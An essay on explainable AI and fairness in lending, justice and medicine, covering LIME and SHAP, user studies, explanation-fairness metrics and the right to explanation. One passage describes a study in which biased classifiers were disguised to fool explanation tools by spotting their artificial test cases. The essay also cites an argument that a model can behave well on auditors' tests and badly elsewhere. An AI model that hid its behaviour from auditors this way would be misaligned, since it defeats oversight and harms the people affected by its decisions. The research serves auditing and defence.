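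### What explanation tools can and cannot find

Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. They feed the model altered versions of the same case and observe how the result changes, without looking inside it. For a rejected loan applicant, such a tool might show that her debts counted heavily against her and her income slightly in her favour. Researchers call these explanations "post hoc" because the tool produces them after the prediction, for a model that is not interpretable on its own.

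Explanation tools have helped people find bias. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study of models that predicted whether young offenders would offend again. The researchers used LIME and found that, when static variables (facts a young person cannot change) were available, the models relied largely on them. They took this as a sign that the models were learning to be biased. The finding gave developers something specific to investigate, but relying on fixed facts is not the same as treating one group worse than another, so someone would still have to compare the models' errors between groups.

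In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed both what the tools can find and how they can fail. They built deliberately discriminatory classifiers, including one that used ProPublica's data on Florida defendants and rated every Black defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. LIME exposed it easily. In one defendant's case, the tool gave race a weight of −0.42 and the other inputs an average weight of zero.

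Slack and colleagues then disguised the classifiers by exploiting the tools' use of artificial test cases, which look different from real ones. In the same defendant's case, LIME now gave race a weight of zero and an irrelevant input a weight of 0.42. The table gives the share of cases in which the disguise removed the protected characteristic from first place in the tool's ranking.

| Data | Protected characteristic | LIME | SHAP |
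|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 American communities, with crime rates | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German borrowers | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers disguised to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the originals. Fooling SHAP was harder, and the classifiers disguised for it agreed with the originals in only 75 to 91 per cent of cases, so the deceiver gave up some of the discrimination to hide the rest. A disguise designed for LIME also failed against SHAP, and an auditor who used both tools would have caught some of the deception.

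This experiment shows what a dishonest company could do, but it does not measure how many companies do it. Auditors could still have detected the bias without relying on explanations, because the disguise designed for LIME did not change the decisions. A table of ratings by race would have shown 100 per cent of Black defendants rated high-risk and none of the others.

Researchers have since worked on better defences against such attacks, including *SHLIME* (2025). Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, doubt that any defence can be complete. They argue that for every tool that sees only a model's inputs and outputs, there can be a fair model and an unfair one that receive identical explanations, so such a tool can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Their proof, which they only sketch, relies on a model that behaves well on the auditor's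 test cases and badly elsewhere. The argument casts far more doubt on explanations that show no bias than on those that do. If LIME attributes a decision to race, an auditor still has good reason to investigate.

An explanation can mislead people about fairness even when nobody has manipulated it. At the hypothetical bank that deducts points for part-time work, an accurate explanation tool would show no weight for sex, although fewer women than men get loans. Deck and colleagues point out that a low weight for a protected characteristic neither guarantees equal results between groups nor is necessary for them. If the bank corrected the gap by adding points for women, approval rates would be equal, but sex would have a high weight.

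Companies can also choose which true explanation to give. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a lender that tells a woman it would have approved her with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The lender knows that it would also have approved her if she had been a man, but leaves that out. The explanation is true, but she cannot contest a reason the lender has withheld. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment by John-Mathews in which providers had an incentive to pick the explanation least likely to reveal unfair treatment, because it brought them fewer complaints.

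Requiring models to be simple enough to explain can make them less accurate and less fair. Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021), in *On Fairness and Interpretability*, report a result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that a more complex model can improve on a simple one in both respects. Suppose a lender's simple scorecard gives the same low score to everybody without a credit history, which includes most recent immigrants. A more complex model might recognise those who have paid their rent on time for years, and so treat immigrants better, even though it would be harder to explain.

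### Whether people judge fairness better with explanations

The Toronto Declaration's call for public scrutiny assumes that people can use explanations well. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested this with more than 160 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers saw four types of automatically generated explanation and judged whether the system was fair. They regarded some types as inherently less fair, while other types made them more confident that the algorithm was fair. Some types were better at exposing unfairness throughout a model, and others at exposing discrepancies in particular cases. The workers' earlier opinions about algorithms also affected their reactions.

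These results suggest that the choice of explanation matters as much as whether there is one, which fits the lending examples. However, the workers were judging a system that did not affect them. A person who has been denied a loan may read the same explanation differently.

To say that explanations make people judge *better*, a researcher needs to know whether the system really is fair. Good explanations should lower people's opinion of an unfair system and raise it for a fair one. Deck and colleagues found that much of the research asks instead whether explanations make people feel that a system is fair, and they doubt that this is a sensible goal. They cite three findings that point in different directions:

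- Shulner-Tal and colleagues found that people judged mainly by whether the result was good for them, and tended to call a bad result unfair whatever the explanation.
- Angerschmid and colleagues found that explanations could raise trust and ratings of fairness even when the scenario presented the model as unfair.
- Starke and colleagues, in a review of such studies, noted that ratings fell when explanations helped people to understand a biased distribution.

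Explanations did what the detection claim requires only in the third case. The second case is worrying because a company could use explanations to make an unfair system more acceptable to the people it harms.

There is less evidence that explanations help people contest decisions. Deck and colleagues found proposals for what an explanation must contain for people to use it to challenge a decision or improve their chances next time, but they knew of no adequate tests of these proposals in practice. In one study, people questioned whether the explanations gave them anything to act on. A convincing test would compare how often people with and without explanations get a wrong decision reversed.

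Experiments with people are rare throughout the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers for terms such as "user experiments". It found 253 that used such terms and 128 (0.7 per cent of the total) that had evaluated explanations with people. A keyword search can miss papers, but even if this one missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7 per cent. The share is somewhat higher in fairness research, where 29 of the 175 articles in the earlier survey (17 per cent) studied people.

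### When explanations are themselves unequal

Explanations can also be a source of unfairness. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares fidelity, or how closely explanations match what the model does, across different groups. If a bank's explanations are accurate for most men but often wrong for women, a woman who follows the advice in her refusal letter is more likely to be refused again. This can happen even if the bank approves men and women at the same rate.

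Popoola and Sheppard's survey, which covers more than 300 publications, gathers such measures under one criterion. Among people who are alike in every respect that matters to the decision, the explanations should not depend on which protected group they belong to. In symbols:

P(E ∈ S | X = x, A = a) = P(E ∈ S | X = x, A = b)

Here E is the explanation a person receives, and S is any set of explanations, such as all letters that mention part-time work. X is the relevant facts about the person, and A is the protected characteristic, with a and b as two groups, such as women and men. The left side is the probability that a woman with the facts x gets a letter in S, and the right side is the probability for a man with the same facts. These probabilities must be equal for every set of explanations, every combination of facts and every pair of groups.

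The bank that openly deducts five points for being a woman fails this test because every woman's letter mentions the deduction and no man's does. But if the bank leaves the deduction out of its letters, men and women with the same income and repayment record may receive the same text, and the bank passes. Passing is therefore evidence of a fair model only if the explanations are accurate. Popoola and Sheppard accept that a model and its explanations can differ in fairness.

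Whether the bank that deducts points for part-time work passes the test depends on which facts count as relevant. Suppose that at every level of income and repayment record, 40 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men work part-time. If working hours are relevant, the test compares part-time women with part-time men, who get identical letters, and the bank passes. If only income and repayment record are relevant, the bank fails, because women are four times as likely as men to receive a letter about part-time work. Popoola and Sheppard exclude proxies, meaning facts that stand in for a protected characteristic, from the relevant facts. Someone still has to decide whether working hours are a proxy for sex or a fair sign of risk, because the formula does not determine this.

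A simpler measure is the difference between two groups' average explanation quality, which Popoola and Sheppard write as ΔVEF. An auditor scores each explanation from 0 to 1, for example by removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much worse the model then predicts. If men's explanations average 0.80 and women's 0.65, ΔVEF is 0.15.

Two groups can have the same average explanation score even when one group gets fewer useful explanations. Suppose every man's explanation scores 0.7, while half the women's score 0.9 and half score 0.5. Both averages are 0.7, so the gap is zero. But if an explanation needs a score of 0.6 to be useful, all the men and only half the women have a useful one. A second measure, ΔREF, compares the shares above such a threshold and would give a gap of 0.5.

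Neither an average nor a threshold measures whether people can use the explanations they receive. Popoola and Sheppard propose two further requirements relevant to the claim about contesting decisions. First, acting on an explanation should not burden one group more than another. For example, advice to earn $15,000 more may be accurate for everyone but out of reach for people who face barriers in the job market. Second, all groups should be equally able to understand, contest and act on an explanation. Their survey found no existing measure that covers this second requirement.

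AI ethics principles rarely address whether explanations serve different groups equally. UNESCO, for example, wants the benefits of AI to reach every language group but does not apply the same idea to explanations. An issuer that values explanations because they let people contest decisions would have to apply it to be consistent, since an appeals process is hardly fair if one group can understand the reasons and another cannot. Popoola and Sheppard offer a definition and a research programme, but their loan example is hypothetical, and how unequal real explanations are still needs to be measured.

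### The argument that people are owed reasons

The weakness of explanation tools does little to undermine the claim that explanation is part of fairness itself. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, observes that people generally agree that explainable AI is valuable but differ significantly about why. Philosophers and lawyers who defend a duty to give reasons base this duty on what institutions owe people, whether or not the reasons uncover a mistake.

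Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes of giving reasons in law. Having to give reasons makes officials decide more carefully. Giving reasons also helps people challenge decisions, shows respect for the person concerned as an autonomous human being, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

Respect for the person is the purpose closest to the constitutive claim. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues give the example of supreme courts, which publish reasons although nobody can appeal against their rulings. If reasons mattered only for appeals, a final court could just announce who had won. One could reply that its reasons also guide lower courts and allow public criticism, so the example does not completely separate respect from other purposes. But it does show that reasons have value even when no appeal is possible.

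Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people who cannot get explanations lack "informed self-advocacy", meaning they cannot have a say in the rules, adjust their behaviour to them, or hold anyone responsible for mistakes. The paper begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is accused of, and then turns to Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced a system for evaluating teachers and used its results in deciding whom to dismiss. Teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

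According to Vredenburgh, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. The argument covers institutions that people cannot easily avoid and in which some people have authority over others, including private institutions that distribute important goods. These institutions would owe people an explanation of the rules and of what caused a decision, along with free help from experts.

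Vredenburgh's argument goes further than the contest claim. A woman who was correctly refused a loan has no grounds for appeal, but she can still use the reasons to plan, perhaps by paying off a debt before she applies again. The argument stops short of the full constitutive claim because Vredenburgh defends explanations as a means of self-advocacy. If the applicant could do nothing with the reasons, the case for giving them to her would have to rest on respect.

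The main opposing argument comes from medicine. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) report Alex John London's argument that accuracy matters more than explainability, since doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without fully understanding how they work. Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy produces better results overall, but object that a hospital allocating livers for transplant must also follow a fair procedure, which requires explainability.

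Their objection is convincing because allocation differs from treatment. A patient who takes lithium wants the same thing as her doctor, so evidence that the drug works may satisfy her. But a patient passed over for a liver can accept that the program is accurate and still ask why someone else came first. Their case depends partly on the detection claim, however, because they count avoiding bias among the things explainability protects. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) also looks beyond accuracy and connects explainability with procedural justice.

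Other writers agree that people deserve reasons but deny that these must come from the model's inner workings. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, includes the argument that justice in health care has only ever required good reasons for decisions and a chance to challenge them, and that hospitals can often provide both even when they use tools nobody can explain. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that openness about an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to achieve procedural fairness and contestability. In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu emphasize whether a decision is justifiable.

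Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that no such right exists in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT Research (2025), a group both are affiliated with, they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. They accept that explanations sometimes serve an important moral purpose, so they would presumably allow some specific duties to explain.

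The disagreement is partly about the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. A bank explains why it refused a loan by telling the applicant that her debts exceed 40 per cent of her income. It justifies the refusal by showing that people above that limit default far more often and that the limit does not unfairly disadvantage women. A bank with an opaque model could offer some justification, such as the model's accuracy and its results for men and women, even if it could not explain any individual refusal.

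Deepak P and colleagues similarly propose that an organisation publish, in plain language, the idea of fairness its system aims at, and then tell each person how the decision about her fits that idea. Applicants would learn more about fairness from this than from a list of weights. But a loan applicant might learn only that the bank approves equal shares of the men and women who would repay, not why it refused her.

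Under the constitutive claim, the bank owes the applicant its actual reasons, which is the hardest requirement to meet when a machine is involved. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that giving reasons works by putting pressure on a human decision-maker, which software does not feel. The people who choose and configure the software can feel it, so giving reasons can still serve some of its purpose. Taylor's *Explanation and the right to explanation* argues that the moral grounds for wanting explanations often call for kinds that automated systems can hardly give. A bank that runs LIME on an opaque model can send the applicant only an estimate of what moved the score. A good estimate may help her appeal, but the bank still could not tell her why it thought that score was a good reason to refuse her.
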